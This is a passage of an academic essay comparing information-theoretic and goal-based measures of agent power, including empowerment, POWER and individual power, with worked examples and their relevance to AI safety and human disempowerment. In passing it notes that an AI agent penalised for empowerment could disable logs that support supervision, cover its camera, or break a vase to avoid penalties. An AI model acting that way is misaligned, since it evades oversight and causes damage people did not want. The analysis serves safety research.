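With noise, two switches can have the same capacity but give very different chances of success on a single attempt. The noisy switch has a capacity of 0.531 bits per use. So does a switch that never does the opposite of what the agent intends but blows a fuse 46.9% of the time, leaving the light broken. Over thousands of attempts, the two could carry the same amount of information, because an observer can see which attempts blew the fuse and ignore them, but can't tell the noisy switch's errors from its successes. But someone who has only one try at turning the light on will succeed 90% of the time with the noisy switch and 53% of the time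 with the other.

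## Empowerment compared with the ability to attain goals

Capacity can't reflect a preference for the noisy switch over the one that blows a fuse, because its formula contains no goals. Two other measures of power combine many possible goals, so they can be used without knowing which one the agent has.

### POWER

Some philosophers define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turn this idea into a formula for Markov decision processes. A reward function R stands for a goal. The optimal value V\*(s) is the total reward that an agent collects from state s if it follows the best policy for R, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Then

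POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

where the average runs over reward functions drawn from some chosen distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer affect the reward for where it already is. The factor in front keeps the result on the scale of a single step's reward. (Turner and colleagues also prove that optimal policies tend to seek POWER, which is a claim about behaviour.)

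Suppose the rewards of different states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A dead end then has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward of a single state. If the agent can settle in either of two states, POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two rewards. With k such options, POWER is k/(k + 1) and empowerment would be log₂ k. Both measures therefore rank states by their number of options, but going from 10 options to 1,000 adds 6.6 bits of empowerment and raises POWER only from 0.909 to 0.999.

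POWER also depends less than empowerment on the agent's exact position. Turner and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of two states that can reach each other in one step with certainty differs by at most 1 − γ. In the ten-by-ten maze, ten-step empowerment ranges from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, whereas POWER becomes the same in every cell as γ approaches 1, because a patient agent can always walk out of a dead end and loses POWER only by doing something it can't undo.

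Turner and colleagues argue that empowerment sometimes mismeasures an agent's control over the future. One of their objections is that it may not converge as the horizon grows. For example, suppose a shuttle can drive from its depot to either of two stops but must then return. After an odd number of steps it may be at either stop, so its empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number it is always at the depot, so its empowerment is 0 bits. POWER has a limit as γ approaches 1, which for the shuttle is 0.583 with uniform rewards.

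They also object that empowerment ignores some choices along the way. Suppose a visitor walks down one of two corridors and then enters one of two rooms. In the first building, each corridor leads to a different room. In the second, both corridors lead to both rooms. Open-loop empowerment is 1 bit in either building, whether the horizon is one step or two. But a visitor who cares about both the corridor and the room does better in the second building. If the reward for each corridor and each room is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the best total averages 1.33 in the second building and 1.23 in the first.

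These are good objections to measures that use only the final state. Turner and colleagues mention using the capacity from actions to whole trajectories as a possible fix. Directed-information empowerment uses this capacity. It is 2 bits for the better-connected building and 1 bit for the other, and for the shuttle it grows by 1 bit with every round trip.

Both measures can also count options that an agent doesn't know how to use. Some choice of numbers would win the lottery, but it seems wrong to say that everyone who buys a ticket has the power to win. Turner and colleagues suggest replacing the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows. In one of their examples, a state leads to three outcomes, two of which each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards, this state has a POWER of 0.75 for an agent that knows all the actions and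 0.5 for an agent that knows only how to reach the common outcome. The second agent would be better off in a state with two easy options, where its POWER would be 0.667. State-dependent empowerment also counts the outcomes this agent doesn't know how to reach, so it is 1.58 bits for the first state and only 1 bit for the state with two easy options.

### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure the power of people rather than of AI systems. For them, a goal g is a set of states in which the person has what they want. The *capability* C(s, g) is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if the run has ended without it. In every other state,

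C(s, g) = γ × E[C(s′, g)]

where s′ is the next state if the person pursues g. Capability is therefore the probability of attaining the goal, reduced for delay. *Individual power* combines the capabilities for all the goals in a chosen family:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over the goals, and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1 that gives more weight to reliability. Someone who can immediately attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits, the same as the empowerment of an agent with k certain outcomes.

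Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for I from requirements on how a measure of power should behave:

| Requirement | What it settles |
|---|---|
| The names of the goals don't matter, raising any capability raises power, a goal with equal capability in two states doesn't affect how they compare, and unreachable goals add nothing | Power depends on a sum with one term per goal |
| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | Each term grows faster than the capability itself |
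| Delaying all goals equally doesn't change how states compare | Each term is C^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| The power in two unconnected situations adds up | The result is a logarithm |

The derivation of capability is less complete. One of their requirements is that the score be zero exactly when pursuing the goal could never attain it, but the requirements together still allow several formulas. They choose the simplest and call this a pragmatic choice.

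They prefer ζ = 2, partly because of a symmetry. If a person can bring about any of k outcomes with certainty, power is log₂ k. If each outcome has probability 1/k whatever the person does, power is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which is −log₂ k when ζ is 2. They interpret the negative value to mean that nature has all the power. Empowerment is zero in this second case, and also when a single outcome is certain. The symmetry seems a weak reason to choose a value of ζ, because the choice can change which of two states has more power.

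Unlike POWER, individual power doesn't assume that people act optimally. Suppose someone choosing from a menu of k options makes mistakes, and is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to get the intended option as any other. With ζ = 2, individual power peaks at 1.09 bits with six options. With 100 options, the person gets the intended one only 7% of the time and individual power falls to −1.05 bits, but empowerment rises to 6.64 bits because it measures only what the menu makes possible.

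### Fewer certain outcomes or more uncertain ones

The measures can disagree even when the agent makes no mistakes. State X offers two certain outcomes. State Y offers four outcomes, and the agent gets the one it aims for with probability 0.8 and otherwise gets one of the other three at random. State Z offers a choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all. It comes from an earlier version of individual power, in Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). Each outcome is one goal, goals are not discounted, and the outcomes last, so POWER is the expected reward of the best action.

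| State | Empowerment (bits) | POWER | Individual power, ζ = 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: two certain outcomes | 1 | 0.667 | 1 |
| Y: four outcomes, hit with probability 0.8 | 0.961 | 0.72 | 1.356 |
| Z: a choice of two coin tosses | 1 | 0.617 | 0 |

Y's empowerment is 2 bits, for the four possible outcomes, minus 1.039 bits of uncertainty about where a shot lands. Of that uncertainty, 0.722 bits is about whether the shot hits and 0.317 bits is about where it goes if it misses. This gives Y an empowerment of 0.961 bits, slightly less than X's.

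For POWER, the agent aims at the best of the four outcomes, which has an average reward of 0.8. The other three average 0.4, because the average over all four is 0.5. The expected reward is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72, which is more than the 0.667 available in X.

Noise removes more than half of Y's 2 bits of capacity but only a tenth of its expected reward. Expected reward falls in proportion to the chance of a miss, and even a miss brings some reward. Capacity falls faster because entropy rises steeply as soon as there is any uncertainty. A miss rate of just 1% would reduce capacity by 4.8% and expected reward by 0.5%. An observer's uncertainty about which outcome the agent was aiming at reduces capacity, whereas reward depends only on the outcome reached. If Y's hit rate is between 67% and 81%, Y ranks above X by POWER but below X by empowerment.

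Noise lowers capacity only when it lets different choices lead to the same outcome, which doesn't happen in state Z. The two coin tosses have no outcomes in common, so anyone who sees the result knows which toss the agent chose, and empowerment is still 1 bit. But the agent can't control how either toss lands, so both goal-based measures rank Z below X.

Individual power ranks Y above X for every ζ up to about 3.1. Beyond that, the preference for reliability is strong enough to reverse the order.

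With ζ = 1, individual power is at least as large as empowerment in a one-step world where each outcome is a goal and the person is fully rational. Heitzig and Potham prove this by adding up the best available chance of each outcome to get a total, Z₀, which for Y is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. Dividing the best chances by Z₀ gives a probability distribution over outcomes. No action makes any outcome more than Z₀ times as likely as it is under this distribution, so every action's outcome distribution lies within log₂ Z₀ bits of it. Empowerment is the smallest radius that covers all the actions' distributions, so it can't exceed log₂ Z₀, which is the individual power. For Y, the bound is 1.678 bits. The bound no longer holds if the person makes mistakes, as the menu shows.

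### From attained goals to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through what an observer could learn. Suppose a person pursues one of N goals, and an observer who considers all of them equally likely watches the whole sequence of states. *Goal revelation* is the mutual information between the goal G and this sequence, written ξ. It can't exceed log₂ N bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

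B(s) ≤ I(G ; ξ | s) ≤ I(A → ξ | s) ≤ E(s)

where B is a floor calculated from individual power, I(A → ξ | s) is the person's realised influence, and E is directed-information empowerment. The inequalities hold for the following reasons.

1. *Attaining goals reveals them.* Suppose no sequence satisfies two goals. The observer can guess that the person was pursuing whichever goal the sequence satisfies. The probability of a wrong guess is at most e = 1 − 2^I/N, where I is individual power. (With ζ = 1 and no discounting, 2^I/N is the average chance of attaining the goal.) Fano's inequality limits the uncertainty that remains after such a guess. The observer may be unsure whether the guess is right, which costs at most h(e), the entropy of a coin with probability e. If it is wrong, there are N − 1 other goals to choose from. So B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1), or zero if e is above (N − 1)/N.
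2. *A goal can show only through actions.* Realised influence equals goal revelation plus the influence that remains once the goal is known, and this remainder can't be negative. It comes from variation in the person's actions that the goal doesn't explain, such as experimenting or hesitating.
3. *Actual behaviour is one of the possible behaviours.* Empowerment is the maximum over all feedback policies, so it is at least the influence that the person's own behaviour generates.

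The second step needs directed information because actions can depend on states as well as goals. Suppose a coin flip determines whether a light is on, and a person nods if the result is the one they wanted. Someone who sees only the light learns nothing about the goal, but someone who also knows whether the person nodded can infer it. The usual proof about mutual information therefore doesn't apply, because it requires goals and states to be independent given the actions.

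If the person follows a fixed rule for each goal, goal revelation and realised influence are equal. The thermostat had no realised influence because its goal and rule were known. An observer who doesn't know the person's goal can't predict their actions, so even a person who always follows the rule has realised influence.

In state Y, all four quantities equal 0.961 bits for an agent that aims at the outcome it wants. If the same four goals apply in state X, the agent can attain only two of them. With ζ = 1, the floor for X is then 0.208 bits, although its empowerment is still 1 bit. For a fixed number of goals, higher individual power never lowers the floor, so the floor ranks Y above X.

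The floor requires goals that exclude one another, which rules out pairs like "home by six" and "home by seven". Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove another floor for overlapping goals. It compares how often people attain the goal they pursue with how often a sequence would satisfy a randomly chosen goal. If these rates are p and q, goal revelation is at least

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

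With four goals and a success rate of 0.8, the floor is 0.961 bits if each sequence satisfies one goal on average, but only 0.278 bits if it satisfies two. The floor is lower in the second case because success is weaker evidence of which goal a person had when half the goals are satisfied anyway. An analyst could estimate the success rate and the average share of goals satisfied from records of people using a system, provided the records include each person's goal.

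### Influence over things that nobody wants

None of the inequalities holds in reverse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person in a hub with doors to four rooms and a board of seven switches. The person wants to be in one of the rooms and has three steps. A robot can either let the doors work and freeze the board, or let the board work and block the doors.

| What responds | Empowerment (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Chance of attaining the goal |
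|---|---|---|---|
| The switches | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| The doors | 3.70 | 2 | 1 |

With the board active, the person can flip any one of seven switches or do nothing at each of three steps, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories, or 9 bits. With the doors active, the person can enter one of four rooms at one of the three steps, or wait throughout, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. Empowerment is therefore higher in the arrangement where no goal is attainable. Adding switches or steps can make the difference arbitrarily large.

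Directed-information empowerment counts whole histories, but the problem remains when only the final state is counted. After three steps, the board can be in any of 64 settings, which gives 6 bits of empowerment, while the person at the doors can be in any of five places, which gives 2.32 bits.

The example is artificial, but its imbalance is common, since a rich environment has far more distinguishable states than people have goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people care whether a room is clean and not where each particle of dust lies.

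A theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) seems to show the opposite, but it assumes that the person can reach every state and that rewards favour no state over another. Under these assumptions, over a long enough horizon, a person's *effective* empowerment, which depends on what they actually do, sets a lower bound on the square of their average reward. Ji and colleagues' guarantee about adapting to random rewards makes the same assumption about rewards. The four goals violate it, since they all concern rooms and none concerns the board.

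Measuring influence from actual behaviour would also avoid this mistake. A person who keeps trying the blocked doors never touches the board, so their realised influence is zero with the board active and 2 bits with the doors active. But a bored person who played with the switches could still have a realised influence of up to 9 bits.

### Buttons with the wrong labels

Goal revelation doesn't guarantee attainment either. In another example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has two possible goals and presses the button for the one they want. The button works nine times in ten and otherwise produces the same visible failure whichever button it was. Now swap the wiring, so that each button delivers the other goal:

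| Buttons | Goal revelation (bits) | Chance of attaining the goal | Floor (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly wired | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.531 |
| Swapped | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

An observer who knows the wiring learns just as much when the buttons are swapped, as with the channel that flips every symbol. Relabelling the outcomes never changes mutual information, so any calculation based on goal revelation alone gives the same result for the panel that works and the one that always gives people the wrong thing.

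The floor for the correct wiring is well below 0.9 bits because it is calculated from the success rate alone. It must therefore hold even if misses produce the other goal, as they do with the noisy switch, whereas here the observer can see that the attempt failed.

The swapped buttons score zero only while the person trusts the labels. Someone who discovered the swap would press the other button and again succeed nine times in ten. Empowerment is 0.9 bits either way, and POWER doesn't change either, because it assumes an optimal agent. The right answer depends on whether we want to know what the panel allows or what this person can do with it today. The second question often seems more relevant for someone using an unfamiliar AI system. Swapped labels would at most briefly hinder a capable AI system that can experiment.

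### How often the measures agree

These examples could be rare, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 50,000 randomly generated states, 50 in each of 1,000 environments. In every state, a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, and each outcome was one of the five goals. The researchers drew the outcome probabilities for each action at random. The person always chose the action with the best chance of attaining the goal.

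The chain of inequalities held in every state, as it must. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. In about a third of the states, at least two goals had the same best action, so an observer couldn't tell those goals apart. But most of the uncertainty about people's goals came from the noise.

The researchers then ranked the 50 states in each environment by each measure. They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

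| Measures compared | Average rank correlation | Same state ranked best |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and floor | 0.62 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and floor | 0.58 | Not reported |

A correlation of 0.58 means that two measures put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order. Two unrelated rankings would have the same top state only 2% of the time, so agreement of 41.8% or 57.8% is substantial. When two measures had different top states, the top state on one usually still ranked high on the other. For example, the state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

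In environments like these, someone who can't calculate individual power could reasonably rank states by empowerment instead. But the simulation leaves out both of the problems above, because every outcome is something a person might want and every action does what the person expects. Even so, the correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

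### Who chooses the goals?

Defenders of empowerment can reply that goal-based measures depend on the chosen goals, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of POWER. For example, if the distribution over reward functions always places all the reward on one dead end, that dead end has the highest possible POWER.

Suppose one state offers copies of all the options that another state offers, and some more. If a reward distribution gives the state with fewer options more POWER, exchanging the rewards of corresponding states produces a distribution that gives it less POWER than the other state. The state with more options therefore has at least as much POWER as the other under at least half of the rearrangements of any reward distribution. But this count treats all rearrangements as equally relevant, and real goals may not be spread so evenly.

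Individual power depends on how finely the goals are divided. Suppose a person can be sure of getting a meal or a lift home. Ignoring delay, these two goals give an individual power of 1 bit. If "a lift home" is replaced with eight goals, from "home by five" to "home by midnight", individual power rises to 3.17 bits, although the same lift satisfies all eight and the person can do nothing new. Heitzig and Potham recognise that the choice of goals can distort the result or let someone manipulate it.

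A list of goals can also omit one that matters. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) simulated a person who was trying to reach a goal on a grid but had heavy blocks on all four sides. A helper could move the blocks but didn't know the goal. One version of the helper inferred the goal from the person's movements, and another tried to increase the person's empowerment.

| Helper | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
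|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, with every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The inferring helper sometimes put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside the block and gave no further clues. The empowerment helper avoided this failure but took longer than an inferring helper with a good list of candidate goals. The inferring helper that treated every cell as a candidate failed half the time, even though the right goal was on its list. The experiment is good evidence that acting on a wrong guess about the goal is dangerous, but weaker evidence against POWER or individual power, which combine many goals instead of choosing one.

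There is also a theoretical argument for doing without a list. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) studies agents that learn skills by maximising mutual information before they know their reward. It proves that these skills are not optimal for every reward function, but that, under an assumption about how the agent adapts, they give it the best starting point against an adversary who picks the reward that would cause it the most regret. This standard is sensible for someone who has no idea what the goal will be, but too cautious for someone who knows that people want to enter rooms.

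Heitzig and Potham suggest that one could avoid a separate list by treating every state in the world model as a goal. This would bring back the problem with the switches. The board would have 64 goals within three steps and the doors would have five, so individual power would be higher for the board. POWER with independent uniform rewards for every state would also be higher for the board. As γ approaches 1, it approaches 0.992 for the board, which has 128 possible settings in the long run, and 0.833 for the doors.

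The goal-based measures therefore favour the doors only if someone has already decided that the board doesn't matter. That decision is easy to defend for a person who wants to enter a room, but harder to defend for an AI system whose goals are unknown, because the system might want to control the seven switches.

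## What a count of bits leaves out: stakes, sensors, resolution and horizon

Empowerment can rank a board of useless switches above doors that people want to use, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the measure to keep AI systems safe. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) considers using it to stop a robot from causing damage that nobody thought to forbid. One idea is to keep the robot out of positions where it *could* easily cause damage. For example, a cleaning robot should leave its water bucket outside when it enters a server room, even if it has no plan to mop in there. Since empowerment measures what an agent could do, the robot's designers might subtract it from the reward as a penalty, but the paper immediately adds that this "would not quite work".

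### A button and a scribe

Suppose an agent can press a button that cuts the power to a million homes. It can press the button or leave it alone, so its empowerment is at most 1 bit. An agent that can set twenty desk lamps on or off in any combination has 20 bits. With a penalty proportional to empowerment, the lamps would cost twenty times as much as the button, and an agent that had to give up one or the other would keep the button. As Amodei and colleagues put it, empowerment "measures precision of control over the environment more than total impact". (If the agent could switch each home separately, it would have a million bits. Its control would be finer, but the worst it could do would be the same.)

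A count of bits also leaves out how good the outcomes are. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, point out that one strong job offer can be more useful in a salary negotiation than several poor ones. Yet someone who can accept or decline a single strong offer has 1 bit of empowerment, while someone who can accept any one of seven poor offers or decline them all has 3.

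Amodei and colleagues also describe the opposite error, in which someone in the environment is "scribbling down the agent's actions". Every action sequence then leaves a different record, so empowerment reaches its maximum even if the record affects nothing else. In the ten-by-ten maze, where empowerment over ten steps with five actions is otherwise at most 6.41 bits, every cell would have 23.2 bits, even the dead ends. Salge and colleagues get the same uniform result by assuming the agent can sense all its own past actions. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-knowing and all-powerful agent sees no useful differences between situations.

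The scribe has real counterparts, since many computer systems log what their users do. An AI agent penalized for empowerment would have a reason to avoid or disable these logs, which help people supervise it.

Such a penalty could also reward destruction. A robot next to a vase can break it or leave it alone, which counts as 1 bit of empowerment. Breaking the vase removes that choice, so the robot can avoid future penalties by breaking it straight away.

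One possible fix is to penalise only a *fall* in empowerment, compared with doing nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) explains why this would miss some damage. Suppose inaction would leave eight states within reach, and an action removes three of them but opens up three others. Empowerment is 3 bits either way, so the agent gets no penalty. In the paper's example, an agent replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase. This destroys the vase but may leave the agent with as many options as before.

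The paper instead compares the two situations state by state and adds up the losses, so all three lost states count. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) had similarly suggested minimising only the irreversible or "destructive" part of empowerment. Both proposals protect existing options better than a penalty on the total does, but they still need a way to treat the loss of a vase as more serious than the loss of a speck of dust.

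### How finely to describe the world

Suppose a robot can slide a cup to any point on a shelf one metre long. Its empowerment depends on how precisely the cup's position is recorded, even though the robot can do the same things in each case. If the record shows only which half of the shelf the cup is on, the robot has 1 bit of empowerment. If it shows the position to the nearest centimetre, the robot has 6.64 bits, and to the nearest millimetre, 9.97. With perfect precision and no noise, empowerment would be infinite.

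A finer description can raise some states' scores more than others and so change their order. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with its position rounded to the nearest whole number. The agent seems to have 1 bit at 1.5, where it can choose between two outcomes, and 0 bits at 1.0, where it has only one, although the line is the same everywhere.

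*C-STEP* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning for mobile agents, seems to offer some reassurance. It adds noise to a deterministic system to keep the capacity finite, and argues that the noise level can't affect which state scores highest because it shifts every state's score equally. However, the derivation leaves the noise out of one of its two terms, so the result holds only when the noise is small compared with the distances the agent can cover. A larger error can reverse the order:

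| Where the agent can stop | Empowerment with a typical error of 1 mm | Empowerment with a typical error of 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a stretch of 1 m | 7.9 bits | At most 0.16 bits |
| Anywhere on two stretches of 30 cm, 10 m apart | 7.2 bits | About 1 bit |

Empowerment depends mostly on the total length within the agent's reach when measurements are precise, but when they are crude it depends only on whether the agent can reach two places far enough apart for the measurements to distinguish.

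*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that heat and sensor noise give any real device a finite resolution. Empowerment is therefore finite, but it still counts a lot of trivial detail, such as which millimetre of the shelf the cup is on.

A better fix is to restrict the outcome to what matters. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a matrix to pick out the parts of the state the agent wants to control. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) calculates capacity over a chosen grouping of states, so that differences within a group don't count. The scribe stops being a problem if the notebook isn't part of the outcome. But someone has to decide what to leave out, and they can get it wrong. If the notes are instructions that a thousand employees will follow, excluding the notebook leaves out the scribe's most important effect.

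Merging outcomes never increases capacity, so the button scores at most 1 bit however its outcomes are grouped. It can rank above the lamps only if we ignore most of what the lamps can do.

### Making some outcomes count for more

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* suggests giving each state its own weight and perhaps learning the weights from human feedback. Such weights are easy to add to a measure that sums losses state by state, but harder to add to channel capacity.

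One alternative is to measure how much harm an agent could do instead of counting bits. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this for agents that work together. It penalises an agent for being in a position where a teammate could greatly reduce its reward by acting against it for one step. If each home without power and each lamp that goes out counts as a loss of 1, this approach scores the button at 1,000,000 and the lamps at 20.

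That order is clearly better. But the numbers are based on assuming that losing electricity at home is only as bad as losing a desk lamp, and correcting this takes another judgement about what matters. The worst-case loss also doesn't depend on how many options the agent has, so a single button for all the homes scores the same as a million separate switches.

Physical distance would be a poor guide to power, though it might seem like a more neutral weight. Someone who pushes a sofa across a room moves far more than someone who presses the button. Researchers who train robots to learn varied skills have tried using distance because their mutual-information objectives had a similar weakness. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) explains that these objectives can be maximised through tiny differences, such as those in a simulated robot's joint angles, so its method favours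 skills that move the robot further. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) objects that maximising the distance travelled can produce simple or trivial behaviour, and *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) concludes that the choice of distance measure ultimately governs what the robot learns.

Any weighting that ranks the button correctly therefore brings back the value judgements that empowerment was meant to avoid. This may be acceptable when people already agree on the judgement, as they surely do about desk lamps and the electricity supply. But the measure is then goal-based, and anyone who uses it has to defend the goals.

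### What the agent can sense

In the original definition, the outcome is what the agent detects through its own sensors. Klyubin and colleagues deliberately distinguished this from what other agents or an all-knowing observer would detect. This suits a drive that an animal could use to guide its own behaviour, but it is risky in a measure of what an AI system could do to everyone else.

Suppose a factory's control system can open or close two valves. One valve fills a tank that has a gauge, and the other releases waste into a river, where the system has no sensor. Its empowerment is 1 bit if the outcome is the gauge reading and 2 bits if the outcome is the state of the tank and the river. If the gauge breaks, the sensor-based score falls to 0 bits, although the system can still pollute the river. A robot penalized for sensor-based empowerment could therefore lower its score by covering its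 camera. Amodei and colleagues similarly warn that a robot rewarded for an office free of messes might disable its vision so that it doesn't find any.

Csaky proves that capacity over world states exceeds capacity over observations by at most the greatest uncertainty about the state that could remain after seeing the observation. For the river with a working gauge, this limit is 1 bit, which is exactly the difference between the scores.

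Csaky shows that the sensor-based score is a safe substitute for the world-state score only if the two are close for *every* option under consideration. If both scores run from 0 to 1 and never differ by more than 0.1, the option with the best sensor-based score has a world-state score at most 0.2 below the best available. There is no such guarantee if the scores are close only for the option the agent chooses.

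Using world states is usually the right fix when the question is how much power an AI system has. Song and colleagues define their measure this way to capture an agent's "true influence". But the evaluator then has to know or estimate things the agent can't see. World states also reintroduce trivial details, such as logs and specks of dust, so the evaluator still has to decide which parts of the world to include.

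### How far ahead to look

A longer horizon can change which state scores highest. A traveller at a crossroads can be in any of eight villages after an hour, but the roads go no further, so the crossroads scores 3 bits with a horizon of either one hour or three. A traveller on a railway platform can only wait or board a train in the first hour, which scores 1 bit, but can be in any of 64 towns after three hours, which scores 6.

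Ji and colleagues found a similar shift in a room divided by a wall with a door. They discounted the future instead of fixing the number of steps. With a discount rate of 0.5, or an average horizon of about two steps, empowerment was high in the doorway and in the middle of each half of the room. With a rate of 0.95, or about twenty steps, the highest values followed the position of the door.

A very long horizon hides the difference between a junction and a dead end. With 100 steps, an agent in the ten-by-ten maze can reach every cell from every other, so Salge and colleagues give every cell the same score, log₂ 100 or 6.64 bits. A very short horizon leaves out everything more than a few steps away.

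Turner and colleagues complain that empowerment "requires an arbitrary choice of horizon" and ignores how much the agent discounts the future. An evaluator who knows the agent's discount rate could use it to set the horizon, but the measure would then depend on part of what the agent wants. For an AI system under supervision, it seems more useful to base the horizon on how long the system could act before someone stepped in.

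When no horizon is a natural choice, it is best to report empowerment over a range of horizons. The calculations take longer, and the results may not give a single ranking. For the traveller, the crossroads gives more empowerment over short horizons and the platform gives more over long ones.

### Which actions to include

A robot that can go to any of four rooms has 2 bits of empowerment. If an engineer adds a status light that the robot can set to any of eight colours, there are 32 combinations of room and colour, and the robot has 5 bits. The light adds 3 bits, which is more than the robot gets from being able to move around. It is easy to add actions like this, with visibly different effects that nobody cares about.

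Song and colleagues ran into this problem when they estimated the realised influence of language models on a customer-service benchmark. In the retail part, where all the models passed only 3–7% of the tasks, smaller models scored higher than larger ones. The smaller models made up many different invalid requests to the software tools and received a variety of error messages.

Csaky proposes counting a feature that the agent can control only if changing it would affect the value of the task or help the agent learn something it needs to know. This test correctly excludes the status light, but it might also exclude a cleaning robot's ability to unlock the front door, because that makes no difference to the cleaning. The test is therefore better for choosing useful skills than for noticing power that nobody meant to give the robot.

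A count of bits can also be too high if it includes actions that the agent lacks the resources to take. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) allows only action sequences that fit within the agent's initial budget. On the endless grid, an agent with five steps has 5.93 bits. If its battery lasts for only two moves and waiting uses no charge, it has 3.70 bits. The lower figure is more realistic unless someone replaces the battery.

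### Comparisons that survive

Salge and colleagues seem too optimistic in suggesting that empowerment values remain comparable even if an agent's body changes completely. The status light adds 3 bits to the robot's empowerment, and an engineer could add another 3 bits with a second light. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, notes that the time steps, and the choice between observations and hidden states, can also vary. Two systems' scores may therefore differ just because their evaluators made different choices.

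Comparing different states is much safer when the agent, actions, description of the outcome, noise and horizon are all the same, because many of the arbitrary choices then cancel out. If the status light works everywhere and doesn't affect movement, it adds 3 bits to every cell of the maze, and the dead ends still rank below the junctions. A ranking is more trustworthy if it also holds for several reasonable horizons and resolutions.

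Even a carefully matched comparison can misrepresent the stakes. If the desk lamps are in one room and the button is in another, the same agent still has 20 bits in the lamp room and 1 bit in the button room. The comparison is most convincing when one state offers every option the other does, plus more. An agent that receives a key to ten more rooms can still go everywhere it could before, so its options have grown however the rooms are valued.

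## Power over other agents

When an agent gets a key to ten more rooms, its empowerment rises by the same amount whether the key is a new copy or was taken from a neighbour who had no other, because empowerment is computed for one agent at a time. Taking the key shuts the neighbour out of those rooms, and people worry about power-seeking AI mainly because of cases like this.

Philosophers distinguish *power to* bring things about from *power over* other people. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales asks what must be true for AI empowerment to lead to human disempowerment. To answer that question in bits, we must calculate not only the AI's empowerment but also the human's, which depends on what the AI does.

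### The human's empowerment given the AI's policy

Suppose a person and an AI both act at every step. Once we fix the AI's policy π, the AI is simply part of the person's environment. If the person takes action h, the probability of the next state is

p(s′ | s, h) = Σ π(r | s, h) p(s′ | s, h, r)

where the sum runs over the AI's actions r. (If the AI can't see h before it acts, π depends only on s.) The person now faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and any of the earlier definitions gives *human empowerment given the AI's policy*. Exchanging the roles gives the AI's empowerment given the person's policy.

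Suppose a person and an AI each have a switch for the same light, which follows the AI's switch 20% of the time and the person's the rest of the time. If the AI sets its switch at random, the person gets the intended result 90% of the time and has 0.531 bits of empowerment. If the person instead sets theirs at random, the AI gets its intended result 60% of the time and has 0.029 bits. If the light is rewired to follow the AI's switch 80% of the time, these figures swap, so the AI gains 0.502 bits and the person loses the same amount.

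In another example, a locked door separates a person from a robot in a house, and each can reach two rooms. If the robot unlocks the door, each can reach four, and each one's empowerment rises from 1 bit to 2. The robot gains about twice as much as the AI gained from the rewiring, but nobody loses any empowerment. The size of an AI's gain is therefore a poor guide to how much other people lose.

The person's score also depends on how the AI behaves. The next table supposes that the AI can see the person's switch before setting its own:

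| What the AI does | Person's bits if the AI's switch counts 20% of the time | Person's bits if it counts 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Always matches the person's switch | 1 | 1 |
| Sets its switch at random | 0.531 | 0.029 |
| Reduces the person's influence as far as it can | 0.278 | 0 |

(With the 80% wiring, the AI gets the person down to zero by matching them 37.5% of the time. The light is then equally likely to be on or off whatever the person does.)

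An obedient AI leaves the person with 1 bit under either wiring, so the rewiring doesn't change human empowerment given an obedient policy. That correctly describes what the person can do today, but it is reassuring only as long as the AI keeps obeying. The difference between the person's best and worst scores seems a better measure of the AI's power *over* the person, and the rewiring raises it from 0.722 bits to 1 bit.

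### Why fixed plans suit interacting agents badly

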